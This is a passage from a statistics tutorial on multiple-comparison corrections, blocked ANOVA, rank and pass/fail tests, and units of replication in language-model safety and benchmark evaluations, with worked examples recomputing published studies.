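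*Multiple-Comparison Procedures*, a set of university notes, stresses that this advantage depends on choosing the pairs before seeing the data. *From Minds to Models* (2026) compared language model responses across nine racial conditions, and Tukey's test found no significant difference between any of the 36 pairs. The study then tested one pair that it had not specified in advance, European against Indigenous Australian, and got a p-value of 0.005. That is well below the usual 0.05 threshold for a single planned test, but a Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs raises it to 0.18. The study presents the result only as a hypothesis for later work.

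### Error rates in a simulation

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and found that the Bonferroni correction lowered the family-wise error rate of the six pairwise tests from 19.2% to 4.2%. The overall F test had an error rate of 5.2% and came from a blocked ANOVA, which removes differences between questions.

The uncorrected rate is below the 26% expected from six independent tests because each pair shares a system with four other pairs. For four equally precise, normally distributed means, the exact rate is about 20.3%. The simulated rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so it is within sampling error of the exact rate.

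Mandujano Reyes links this overlap to the models' chances of success on each question, which had a correlation of 0.5. But A–B and A–C would be correlated even if every model had answered different questions, because both contain A's error.

Bonferroni's rate of 4.2% is close to the intended 5%, so the correction loses little power with four systems. The loss grows with the number of systems. For 20 equally safe systems with independent, normally distributed errors, the rate would be about 3.5%.

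In a test on real data, Mandujano Reyes compared six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it. In a second, equally defensible analysis, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, above the corrected cutoff of 0.0033. A result this close to the cutoff, on either side, is weak support for a ranking.

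### Holm's step-down method

Holm's method controls the same error rate as Bonferroni's, however the tests depend on each other, and never finds fewer differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, up to the largest with 0.05. At the first p-value that isn't below its threshold, the evaluator stops and declares that test and all later ones not significant.

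The six comparisons with the standard technique in the contemplative study show how much this can matter:

| Technique | Lead over standard | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemplative alignment | 15.29 | < 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Boundless care | 12.21 | < 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 |
| Non-duality | 11.84 | < 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 |
| Mindfulness | 9.96 | < 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
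| Prior relaxation | 9.44 | < 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| Emptiness | 5.23 | 0.016 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 |

Emptiness differs significantly from the standard technique with Holm's method, but not with Bonferroni's, Dunnett's or Tukey's. The Holm result would count as a finding only if the study had planned these six comparisons as its family, but it tested all 21 pairs. When Holm's method is applied to all 21, the significant pairs are the same eight as with Tukey's test, and emptiness does not differ significantly from the standard technique.

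Relaxing the threshold is safe because only true null hypotheses can produce false positives. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the evaluator reaches the first true one in the sorted list, at least m₀ tests remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. By the union bound, the chance that any of the m₀ p-values falls below 0.05/m₀ is at most 5%.

Holm's method can produce adjusted p-values that look odd, such as the 0.065 shared by the three nonsignificant gaps in Chandrahas's MMLU reanalysis. The other 33 of the 36 pairs were clearly significant, so Holm's method compared the smallest of the remaining three p-values, about 0.022, with 0.05/3, or 0.0167. The p-value was above that threshold, and multiplying it by 3 gives its adjusted value, 0.065. The last two p-values are multiplied by only 2 and 1, but an adjusted p-value can't be lower than the one before it, so they rise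 to 0.065 as well. Chandrahas advises reading these values as a corrected threshold, not as precise estimates for each pair.

If Chandrahas had corrected only for the eight gaps between neighbors, the same three would have failed to reach significance. Holm's method would have passed the five clear results first, again leaving three doubtful ones and a threshold of 0.0167. Under this method, the number of doubtful pairs in a family can matter more than the total number of pairs.

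### Controlling the false discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Controlling it at 5% allows some false positives in a long list of findings, whereas controlling the family-wise error rate limits the chance of having any. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

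This procedure would probably make the differences in all 36 MMLU pairs significant. The largest p-value in an ordinary two-proportion test is about 0.03, which is below the last rank's threshold of 0.05 × 36/36, or 0.05. Because the other 33 differences are clear, the three doubtful ones rank last, where the thresholds are close to the uncorrected 0.05. Someone running a leaderboard could exploit this by adding a few very unsafe systems, since their obvious differences from the other systems would make it easier for narrow gaps at the top to reach significance.

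The procedure also has a weaker guarantee than Bonferroni's or Holm's, because its standard proof requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Another version allows any dependence, but its thresholds are about four times stricter for 36 tests.

Controlling the false discovery rate suits screening. An evaluator who checks hundreds of narrow behaviors for signs that an update made a system less safe can retest any that look worse, and missing a real problem may do more harm than retesting a few false positives. An evaluator who publishes a leaderboard ranking some systems as safer than others should control the family-wise error rate, because readers will consider each claim separately.

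*Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of bias in how language models explain people's successes and failures, bases its main claims on the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate. It uses Holm's method as a stricter check, which fewer of its findings pass. The choice of family still matters when controlling the false discovery rate. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) controls it among the words tested within each comparison but not across its nine domains, its models or its metrics, so it treats patterns across domains as descriptive.

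### Whether Bonferroni is too strict

Arawjo objects that Bonferroni is overly conservative for AI evaluations, where systems answer the same prompts and the comparisons are strongly dependent. For example, a grid of eight models and five prompts has 40 combinations, which make 780 pairs. Bonferroni then requires a gap of about 4.0 standard errors for significance, even if many combinations behave almost alike.

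For 30 or more prompts, Arawjo prefers the Romano-Wolf procedure, which estimates the dependence between the comparisons from the data. It resamples the prompts many times, keeping all the systems' scores on a prompt together, and each time records the largest test statistic that chance alone produces across all the pairs. The 95th percentile of these values is the significance threshold. The procedure then removes the significant pairs and repeats the calculation on the rest. For fewer than 30 prompts, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method, which refines Holm's by using the logic of pairwise comparisons. With four systems, once one pair differs, at most three of the other five pairs can be equal, so the threshold for the second-smallest p-value is 0.05/3 instead of Holm's 0.05/5.

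Arawjo simulated 3 to 20 systems with 15 to 1,000 prompts. In the table, power is how often the truly best system differed significantly from every other system under a given method.

| Method | Error rate, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores | Error rate, pass/fail scores | Power, pass/fail scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 39.3% | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 3.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% | 21.9% |
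| Shaffer | 3.1% | 41.6% | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 4.0% | 41.5% | 3.5% | 22.8% |

These results support the objection, but using Bonferroni lowers power by only about two percentage points. Shaffer's method recovers all of that loss without estimating any dependence. Part of Bonferroni's low error rate comes from the tests that produced the p-values, which are conservative in small samples. For continuous scores, the error rate was 1.4% with 15 prompts and 3.9% with 1,000.

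The main argument for Bonferroni is that its guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another, while Romano-Wolf has to estimate that dependence, and the estimate can be wrong. On real pass/fail data with ten items, Romano-Wolf's error rate was 7.8%. Arawjo advises using Shaffer's method for all comparisons if any system has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome. Many safety evaluations fall below that threshold, since it takes about 500 prompts to produce an average of five failures from a system that fails 1% of the time.

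Holm's and Shaffer's methods have the same guarantee as Bonferroni and more power, so plain Bonferroni is hard to justify for deciding which pairs differ. It remains useful for planning the size of an evaluation and for simultaneous confidence intervals, which step-down methods don't provide in a simple form. With six intervals, each needs a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/6, or 99.17%. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for intervals, which uses 0.95^(1/6), or 99.15%, and gives intervals of almost the same width.

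## When every system answers the same prompts

Benchmarks usually give every system the same prompts, so the scores come in matched sets, one per prompt. One-way ANOVA ignores this matching and counts differences between prompts as error. Some prompts are hard for almost every system and others are easy, so this error can be large enough to hide real differences between systems. One-way ANOVA is therefore the wrong default for benchmark scores. Blocked ANOVA, also called repeated-measures ANOVA, removes the differences between prompts before comparing systems.

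Giving every system the same prompts is an advantage if the analysis takes the shared prompts into account. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* that when systems answer different items, one may score higher only because its items were easier. They gave 79 language models the same 80 items. For 58 of the models, the scores had a reliability of 0.57 for comparing models with each other, but only 0.25 for judging one model's score on its own, where item difficulty also counts as error. These figures imply that item difficulty accounted for about three quarters of the error in the individual scores.

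### Subtracting prompt difficulty

The next table shows the invented scores for systems A and C on the first five prompts. The last two columns contain each system's score minus the prompt's mean.

| Prompt | A | C | Prompt mean | A, adjusted | C, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 85 | +5 | −5 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 65 | +5 | −5 |
| 3 | 85 | 75 | 80 | +5 | −5 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
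| 5 | 95 | 90 | 92.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| **Mean** | 80 | 73 | 76.5 | +3.5 | −3.5 |

The adjustment leaves the seven-point gap between the systems unchanged but removes almost all the scatter within each system. The squared distances of the scores from their own system's mean add up to 1,530 before the adjustment and 40 after it.

A paired t test uses the same idea. The differences between A and C on the five prompts are 10, 10, 10, 0 and 5, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4.5. The standard error of the mean is 4.5/√5, or 2.0, so t is 3.5 and the p-value is about 0.025. Treating the columns as separate samples gives a standard error of 8.7 and a p-value of about 0.45.

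Miller recommended this approach for language model evaluations in 2024 and gave a formula that needs only summary figures:

SE(A − C) = √(SE_A² + SE_C² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_C)

Here r is the correlation between the two systems' scores across prompts. Pairing makes no difference when r is 0. When r is positive, the unpaired standard error is too large and the test misses real differences. A negative r would make the standard error too small and cause extra false positives, but r is usually positive because systems tend to score low on the same prompts.

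In the five-prompt example r is 0.95, far higher than evaluators should expect. Miller uses an r of 0.5 as an illustration and calculates that the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. This is a slip, because the formula gives 1/12, a drop of one half. Miller also uses 1/9 in the power calculation, which gives 969 questions to detect a gap of 0.03. With 1/12, it would take about 727.

A correlation near 0.5 seems typical. Wang (2025) measured paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a difference was about the same as that of a single model's score, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowers the smallest significant gap between typical models from 11 percentage points to 8.

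Pairing can't remove the randomness in each model's answers, because that randomness is independent between models. On HumanEval, combining pairing with averaging over many answers per problem lowers the smallest significant gap to between 2 and 4 points.

Wang's data all come from tests of correctness. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) provides safety data, with about 120 responses to each of 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts, collected while varying the model, the language and cues about whether the model was being tested. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.45 for harmful prompts and 0.31 for benign ones. If those figures hold between pairs of models, pairing would cut the variance of a comparison by 45% and 31%, respectively.

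### The blocked F test

Blocked ANOVA extends pairing to any number of systems by adding a prompt effect to the one-way model:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + δⱼ + εᵢⱼ

As before, μ is the overall mean and τᵢ is the effect of system i. The new term δⱼ is the amount by which prompt j raises or lowers every system's score, and εᵢⱼ is the residual. The blocks can also be domains, as in the 20-model safety study.

The total sum of squares now has three parts. For the invented scores of all four systems on all eight prompts, they are:

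| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between systems | 500 | 3 | 166.7 | 3.26 |
| Between prompts | 2,475 | 7 | 353.6 | |
| Residual | 1,075 | 21 | 51.2 | |
| Total | 4,050 | 31 | | |

The between-system row is the same as in the one-way ANOVA. The old within-system sum of squares, 3,550, has split into 2,475 for prompt difficulty and 1,075 for the residual. The test statistic is

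F = mean square between systems / residual mean square

with k − 1 and (n − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom for k systems and n prompts. F rises from 1.31 to 3.26, and the p-value falls from 0.29 to about 0.04. Estimating the prompt effects uses up seven degrees of freedom, which raises the 5% cutoff slightly, from 2.95 to 3.07. Blocking therefore costs a little power if the prompts are all equally hard.

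With two systems, the blocked F test always gives the same p-value as the paired t test, because F is the square of the paired t. For A and C on five prompts, the between-system mean square is 122.5 and the residual mean square is 40/4, or 10. F is therefore 12.25, which is the square of the paired t, 3.5.

The contemplative prompting study used one-way ANOVA although GPT-4o answered the same 100 prompts under all seven techniques. The blocked test can't be computed from the published means and standard deviations because they don't show how strongly scores correlate between techniques. If the correlation were 0.5 for every pair of techniques, the HSD would fall from 6.4 points to about 4.5, and 12 of the 21 pairs would be significant instead of eight. The study's analysis was therefore probably too strict, but the combined prompt's 3.1-point lead over boundless care would be significant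 only if the correlation exceeded about 0.77.

### Six models on MMLU-Pro

Mandujano Reyes also ran the one-way and blocked tests on the six open models from the MMLU-Pro comparison above. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about safety. The 1,497 questions covered 14 subjects, and the models' accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%.

| Differences removed | F | Degrees of freedom | p-value | Standard error of a difference |
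|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one-way ANOVA) | 2.90 | 5 and 8,976 | 0.013 | 0.0161 |
| Subject | 3.07 | 5 and 8,963 | 0.009 | 0.0157 |
| Question | 4.45 | 5 and 7,480 | 0.0005 | 0.0130 |
| Subject and question | 4.45 | 5 and 7,480 | 0.0005 | 0.0130 |

The rows with a subject term come from mixed models, regressions that treat the systems as fixed and the prompts, or groups of prompts, as random draws from a larger population. Mandujano Reyes first included only a random effect for subject, which barely improved on one-way ANOVA. Every system answered questions in every subject, so a hard subject lowers all six scores and its effect cancels out of any comparison between them. The error still includes differences in difficulty between questions on the same subject.

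The standard error of a difference is √(2 × residual variance/n). With only a subject effect, the residual variance is 0.1834 and the standard error is 0.0157. Adding a question effect assigns 0.057 of that variance to question difficulty, which lowers the residual variance to 0.1265 and the standard error to 0.0130. If a mixed model's standard errors are close to the unpaired ones, the model has probably left out the question effect, which matches scores on the same question.

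Blocking strengthened the overall result but had little effect on the individual pairs. Before correction, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly whether the tests were paired or not. The three that remained significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction were Mistral-7B-v0.1's leads over Yi-6B and over its own instruction-tuned version, and a later instruction-tuned version's lead over the earlier one. In the full mixed model, the comparison with Yi-6B just missed Bonferroni's cutoff, but its p-value of 0.0034 would have been significant under Holm's method, whose threshold for the third-smallest p-value is 0.05/13, or 0.0038.

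### Prompts that come in clusters

Some prompts are closely related, such as translations or paraphrases of one harmful request. Like repeated runs, they provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts, so the ordinary standard error is too small.

Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of prompts in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over those pairs

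Each pair counts twice, once in each order, and s̄ is the system's mean score. If every cluster contains m prompts whose scores have correlation r, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)r). Suppose a benchmark has ten paraphrases of each of 50 harmful requests, and r is 0.3. The true standard error is then 1.9 times the ordinary one, and the 500 prompts estimate the mean about as precisely as 135 unrelated prompts would.

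In a simulation with 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions, Mandujano Reyes found that clustered standard errors averaged about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the ordinary ones in three settings. The ratio grew with cluster size and with the correlation within clusters. In Miller's real examples, the ratio ranges from 1.10 to 3.05 and is largest on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

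These ratios apply to one system's mean score. When two systems answer the same prompts, any difficulty that the prompts in a cluster share cancels out of the comparison. Clustering still matters if the gap between the systems varies from cluster to cluster, for example because one system handles weapons requests well and fraud requests badly. For this case, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences between the two systems' scores.

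Cluster and question effects are the same for every system, so they cancel out of the differences between systems. The MMLU-Pro table confirms this, since F is 4.45 with or without the subject effect. The mixed model with these effects therefore does not generalize Miller's clustered formula for differences, although Mandujano Reyes presents it as doing so. The model also needs a term that lets each system do better or worse in particular clusters. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models in 54 languages, includes such terms for each model-benchmark and model-language pair. Without terms like these, an evaluator who wants to generalize to new clusters will overstate the precision of the comparison.

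### Sphericity

The residual mean square is an average over all pairs of systems, so blocked ANOVA assumes that the variance of the score differences is the same for every pair. This condition is called sphericity. It always holds with two systems, because there is only one pair. With three or more, it often fails because closely related systems behave more alike than unrelated ones. On MMLU-Pro, the paired standard error was 0.0113 for two versions of Yi-6B and 0.0140 for Qwen1.5 against Mistral-7B-v0.1.

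Systems A to D violate the condition badly. The variance of the score differences is 29 for A and C, whose scores rise and fall together, but 207 for B and D. B scored 15 points below D on prompt 3 and 30 points above it on prompt 7.

When sphericity fails, the blocked F test gives too many false positives. In *Repeated measures ANOVA and adjusted F-tests when sphericity is violated*, Blanca, Arnau and colleagues (2023) simulated normally distributed scores for three, four and six conditions, with samples of 10 to 300. The false-positive rate reached 15.9% at the 5% threshold, and larger samples didn't solve the problem.

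The usual correction multiplies both degrees of freedom by a factor ε, which is 1 when sphericity holds and can be as low as 1/(k − 1). The Greenhouse-Geisser and Huynh-Feldt corrections estimate ε differently, and Greenhouse-Geisser is stricter. If only one gives a significant result, Blanca and colleagues recommend Greenhouse-Geisser when its estimate of ε is below 0.60 and Huynh-Feldt when that estimate is between 0.60 and 0.90. They prefer this rule to Mauchly's test, the traditional check for sphericity, which is unreliable when scores aren't normally distributed.

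For the invented scores, the Greenhouse-Geisser estimate of ε is 0.52. Multiplying the degrees of freedom by this estimate reduces them from 3 and 21 to about 1.6 and 11. The p-value rises from 0.04 to about 0.09, so the difference that blocking seemed to reveal is no longer significant.

Readers of a published study can check its F test against the lowest possible ε without seeing the raw scores. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* compared three system prompts on 20 user messages about body image and eating disorders, and reported an F of 8.85 for safety with 2 and 38 degrees of freedom. The lowest possible ε is 1/2, which reduces the degrees of freedom to 1 and 19 and gives a p-value of about 0.008, so the result would be significant however badly the scores violate sphericity.

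Paired t tests avoid the problem because each pair has its own standard error. With a Bonferroni correction for six pairs, the 7.5-point gap between A and C on all eight prompts is significant (p ≈ 0.005). The 10-point gap between A and D is larger but not significant (p ≈ 0.018), because it varies more from prompt to prompt.

### Friedman's test

For Friedman's test, the rank-based counterpart of blocked ANOVA, the evaluator ranks the systems on each prompt separately and calculates each system's mean rank. If the systems are equally safe, the mean ranks should be similar. The statistic is

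χ² = 12n/(k(k + 1)) × (sum of the squared mean ranks − k(k + 1)²/4)

and the evaluator compares it with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Tied systems share the average of their ranks, and a correction for ties raises the statistic slightly.

If 4 is the safest rank, systems A to D have mean ranks of 3.25, 2.88, 1.88 and 2.00. The statistic is 7.4 after the correction for ties, and the p-value is 0.06. *MemCo* (2026), which compared six methods for AI agents, uses a refinement called the Iman-Davenport correction because the classical test can be too strict. The refinement converts χ² into an F statistic:

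F = (n − 1)χ² / (n(k − 1) − χ²)

It gives a p-value just below 0.05 for the invented scores. The data are too weak to support a firm conclusion, whichever version is used.

*The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff* used Friedman's test for its main result. Six models answered 80 user messages under three system prompt conditions, and the study averaged the models' scores to give each message one score per condition. Scores on the safety index differed significantly across conditions (χ² = 77.0, df = 2, p < 0.001). They were significantly lower with a system prompt that called for strong validation of the user's feelings than with a mildly supportive prompt or no prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, Friedman's test was significant (p = 0.006), but no pair of conditions differed significantly after correction.

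The study used a normality check to choose between blocked ANOVA and Friedman's test, so it compared mean scores in two of its four domains and mean ranks in the other two. Choosing one test for all four in advance would have been better.

For pass/fail scores, Friedman's test adds nothing to blocked ANOVA. On any prompt where the results differ, every system that passes ranks k/2 places above every system that fails, where k is the number of systems, so the ranks are a rescaling of the scores. On MMLU-Pro, Mandujano Reyes used Friedman's test as a robustness check and got a χ² of 22.2, with the same p-value as the blocked F test. The two tests had to agree, because the Iman-Davenport formula converts a χ² of 22.2 to an F of 4.45.

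### Pass/fail scores

For two systems with pass/fail scores, McNemar's test uses only the prompts that one system passed and the other failed. Suppose the systems pass 990 and 970 of the same 1,000 prompts, and both fail on five. Then there are five prompts that only the better system fails and 25 that only the worse one fails. If the two were equally safe, those 30 prompts should split about evenly. The 25 to 5 split is 3.7 standard errors from even, while the gap in an unpaired test is 3.2 standard errors.

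For evaluations with 15 to 100 prompts, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test for pass/fail scores and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for graded ones. Arawjo also advises against bootstrap confidence intervals at this size. In the simulations, no bootstrap interval reached 95% coverage for differences in paired pass rates, even with 100 prompts.

A logistic mixed model handles more than two systems and can include other factors. It adds a random prompt effect to ordinary logistic regression:

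log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + τᵢ + δⱼ

Here p is system i's probability of passing prompt j, and δⱼ follows a normal distribution. *RedVox* (2026) used such a model, with random effects for item and speaker, to compare the safety of systems that accept speech. The odds of an unsafe or controversial response were 30 times as high for Voxtral as for GPT-realtime2, a much larger effect than language had.

An alternative is logistic regression fitted with generalized estimating equations (GEE), which *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* used with prompts as clusters. GEE estimates how the odds differ on average across all prompts, while the mixed model estimates how they differ on any given prompt. The mixed model's odds ratios are usually further from 1, so the two methods' ratios aren't directly comparable.

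Like ordinary logistic regression, both methods have trouble with a system that never fails. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a study of how models use tools in different languages, recorded no harmful outcomes for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so its logistic regression excluded all three, leaving 27 models. A safety comparison that excludes the safest systems can't rank them, but McNemar's test still works for any pair that includes one.

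Kuhn and Couch (2025) argue in *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* that regression models like these already solve nearly every version of the problem. They call Miller's paper correct but "very myopic" because its formulas rely on large samples and normal approximations. The criticism is fair for small evaluations and for pass rates near 100%. With many prompts and moderate pass rates, Miller's formulas have the advantage of not assuming any particular pattern of correlation within clusters.

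### Comparing pairs after a mixed model

Tukey's test is exact when every system has the same number of scores and the errors are independent with equal variance. Blocked ANOVA can meet these conditions if every system answers every prompt and sphericity holds. Replacing the MSE with the residual mean square then lowers the HSD from 15.4 points to 10.0 for systems A to D.

Programs still offer the Tukey adjustment for mixed models and unbalanced data, but it is only approximate there because some differences between systems are more precise than others and the software has to estimate the degrees of freedom.

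The recommended replacement starts with estimated marginal means, the scores the mixed model predicts each system would get if all systems answered the same prompts. The evaluator tests the differences between these means and applies Holm's or Bonferroni's correction to the p-values. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) did this with Holm's method for a matrix of 29,140 scores, after fitting random effects for participants and questions. The resulting guarantee depends on accurate p-values, which are also approximate in a mixed model with few clusters, although Mandujano Reyes describes the guarantee as exact.

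Mixed models can also use prompts that some systems didn't answer, while blocked ANOVA normally drops such a prompt for every system. Keeping these prompts works only if the responses are missing for reasons unrelated to safety. If a provider's filter blocked the most dangerous requests before they reached the system, the missing responses would have been unusually informative, and the mixed model's estimates could be badly biased.

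## What counts as one observation: prompts, domains or runs

Standard errors shrink as the number of observations grows, so every test described so far depends on what the evaluator counts as one observation, called the unit of replication. In an AI evaluation, this unit could be a prompt, a whole domain or a single run of a prompt, and the same data can support opposite conclusions depending on the choice.

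In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, the study mentioned earlier, Juan Manuel Contreras of the evaluation company Aymara AI tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025. The company's software generated 25 prompts in each of ten domains, such as misinformation and self-harm, and an LLM judge marked each response safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 prompts that the judge had scored inconsistently, leaving 226, with 20 to 25 per domain. Each model answered each prompt once. A model's domain score is the percentage of its responses in that domain that were safe, and its composite is the mean of its ten domain scores.

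Composite scores ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. A one-way ANOVA on the domain scores was barely significant, with F(19, 180) = 1.68 and p = 0.04, but Tukey's test showed no significant difference between any of the 190 pairs. Contreras attributes this to the small sample of ten evaluations per model and expects a larger evaluation set to reveal real differences.

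### Recomputing the study with domains as blocks

The study's published means and standard deviations are enough to recompute its ANOVA and then add domain as a blocking factor. The recomputed figures are approximate because the published values are rounded.

The squared distances of the 20 composites from the overall mean of 73.2 add up to about 2,030. Multiplying by the ten domain scores per system gives a between-system sum of squares of 20,300, and dividing that by 19 degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 1,069. The MSE is the average of the 20 squared standard deviations, 635. F is therefore 1,069/635, or 1.68, which matches the published value.

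With 20 systems and 180 degrees of freedom, the critical q is about 5.09, so the HSD is 5.09 × √(635/10), or about 41 points. The best and worst systems differ by only 34 points. If all 20 were equally safe, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in four.

Most of that MSE comes from differences between domains. Systems averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, so any system's ten scores vary widely, however safe it is. The squared distances of the ten domain means from the overall mean add up to about 4,300. Multiplying by 20 systems gives a sum of squares of about 86,000. Blocking by domain removes this from the error.

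| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between systems | 20,300 | 19 | 1,069 |
| Within systems | 114,400 | 180 | 635 |
| – Between domains | 86,000 | 9 | 9,553 |
| – Residual | 28,400 | 171 | 166 |

Domain difficulty accounts for three quarters of what the study's test treated as error. Removing it from the error term raises F from 1.68 to about 6.4 (1,069/166). This is significant (p ≈ 0.03) even under the strictest correction for sphericity, which reduces the degrees of freedom to 1 and 9 and raises the cutoff to 5.12.

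The HSD falls to 5.09 × √(166/10), or about 21 points, and about 30 of the 190 pairs now differ significantly. Each of the top five systems (Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Nova Premier, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Nano) scores significantly higher than each of the bottom four. Command R scores significantly lower than all of the top ten. There is still no clear winner, because 14 of the 20 systems are within 21 points of the leader.

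Violations of sphericity don't threaten the F test result, but they could change the count of 30 pairs. The systems' scores have a standard deviation of 6.7 points on misinformation and 24.9 on sexually explicit content, so a few domains contribute most of the residual. The difference between two systems is probably more consistent across domains than the pooled figure of 166 implies for some pairs, and less consistent for others. Checking a particular pair would require a paired test on the two systems' scores in the ten domains. Several gaps are also within half a point of the threshold, so rounding could change which side they fall on.

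### What more prompts would have changed

A larger evaluation set would separate the models, as the study suggests, only if the extra prompts came from new domains. A domain score based on n prompts with pass rate p has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. This variance averages about 60 squared points across the study's 200 domain scores, less than a tenth of the unblocked MSE. Even with unlimited prompts in each domain, the MSE would be about 575 and the HSD about 39 points, which is still larger than the gap between the best and worst models.

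Sampling error also explains at most about a third of the residual of 166 in the blocked analysis. The rest, at least 106, is an interaction between system and domain, meaning that systems are better in some domains and worse in others by more than chance. Adding prompts makes the estimate of this interaction more precise but doesn't reduce the interaction itself.

Generalizability theory, a framework from psychological measurement, turns this reasoning into a planning method. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, divides the work into two stages. A G-study estimates how much variance each source contributes, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict how dependable the scores would be under other designs.

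By this method, adding domains would have helped the comparison of the 20 models more than adding prompts. If Contreras had doubled the number of prompts in the same ten domains, the blocked HSD would have fallen from 21 points to about 19 at best. If new domains varied as much as the old ones, spreading the original 226 prompts over 20 domains would have lowered it to about 17 or less, which is as good as unlimited prompts in ten domains.

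The theory also distinguishes relative error, which includes only what changes the order of the systems, from absolute error, which also includes what raises or lowers all their scores together. Domain difficulty affects every system, so it belongs to absolute error. When a typical system's composite is used to estimate its score on new domains, the standard error is √(635/10), or 8.0 points. For comparing systems on shared domains, it is √(166/10), or 4.1 points. The study's one-way ANOVA used the 8.0-point figure to compare systems.

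### Comparing domains instead of systems

Contreras also ran an ANOVA on the 200 scores to compare the ten domains, with the 20 systems as observations. The result was highly significant (F(9, 190) = 37.37). The average variance within a domain is 255, and the critical q for ten groups is about 4.53, so the recomputed HSD is 4.53 × √(255/20), or about 16 points. This agrees with the confidence intervals in the paper's full list of pairwise results.

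According to the paper's text, the weakest domain, privacy and impersonation, scored significantly lower than every other domain except unqualified professional advice and sexually explicit content. But the full list of comparisons shows that it scored significantly lower than all nine other domains. The gaps for the two supposed exceptions are 29 and 36 points, far above the threshold.

The text also puts misinformation, malicious use and hate speech in a top tier because they don't differ significantly from one another. Illegal activities belongs there too by that standard, since it doesn't differ significantly from any of the three.

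The 20 systems come from only ten developers, and models from the same developer probably have similar weaknesses, so counting them as 20 independent observations probably overstates the sample size. Counting them as ten would raise the threshold for a significant difference to about 23 points, but all nine comparisons with privacy and impersonation would still be significant.

### What each answer generalizes to

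Domains are fixed if the evaluator's conclusion is only about those domains, and random if they represent others the evaluation could have used. The blocked analysis above treats them as random, because it measures the gap between two systems against how much that gap varies from domain to domain.

If the ten domains are fixed, the prompt becomes the unit of replication, and the evidence looks much stronger. Treating each composite as a pass rate on 226 prompts gives a standard error of 2.3 points for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 3.3 for Command R. The standard error of their difference is √(2.3² + 3.3²), or 4.0 points, so the 34-point gap is more than eight standard errors. This is approximate because the composite weights domains equally while the pass rate weights prompts equally, but the domains are similar enough in size that the difference is small.

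A better calculation keeps the domains separate. With a sampling variance of about 60 per domain score, a composite of ten domains has a standard error of √(60/10), or 2.4 points. The next table compares the resulting HSD with the earlier ones.

| Conclusion about | What could have been different | HSD, in points | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 226 prompts, asked again | The systems' responses | Unknown | Unknown |
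| New prompts in the same ten domains | Prompts | About 12 | Nearly 90 |
| New domains like these ten | Domains and prompts | About 21 | About 30 |
| New domains, with a different set for each system | Domains and prompts, separately for each system | About 41 | 0 |

The last row describes the study's own test. Its standard error would have been correct if each system had faced ten domains of its own, some harder than others. The first row is unknown because each system answered each prompt only once, so the data can't show how much a system's answers vary from run to run. The 12-point figure is probably too high because it doesn't account for the systems sharing the same prompts.

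The first two rows correspond to NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The distinction comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks. According to the report, the usual standard error gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes uncertainty about which questions the benchmark happened to contain. The same intervals are valid for generalized accuracy. A mixed model can narrow them, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

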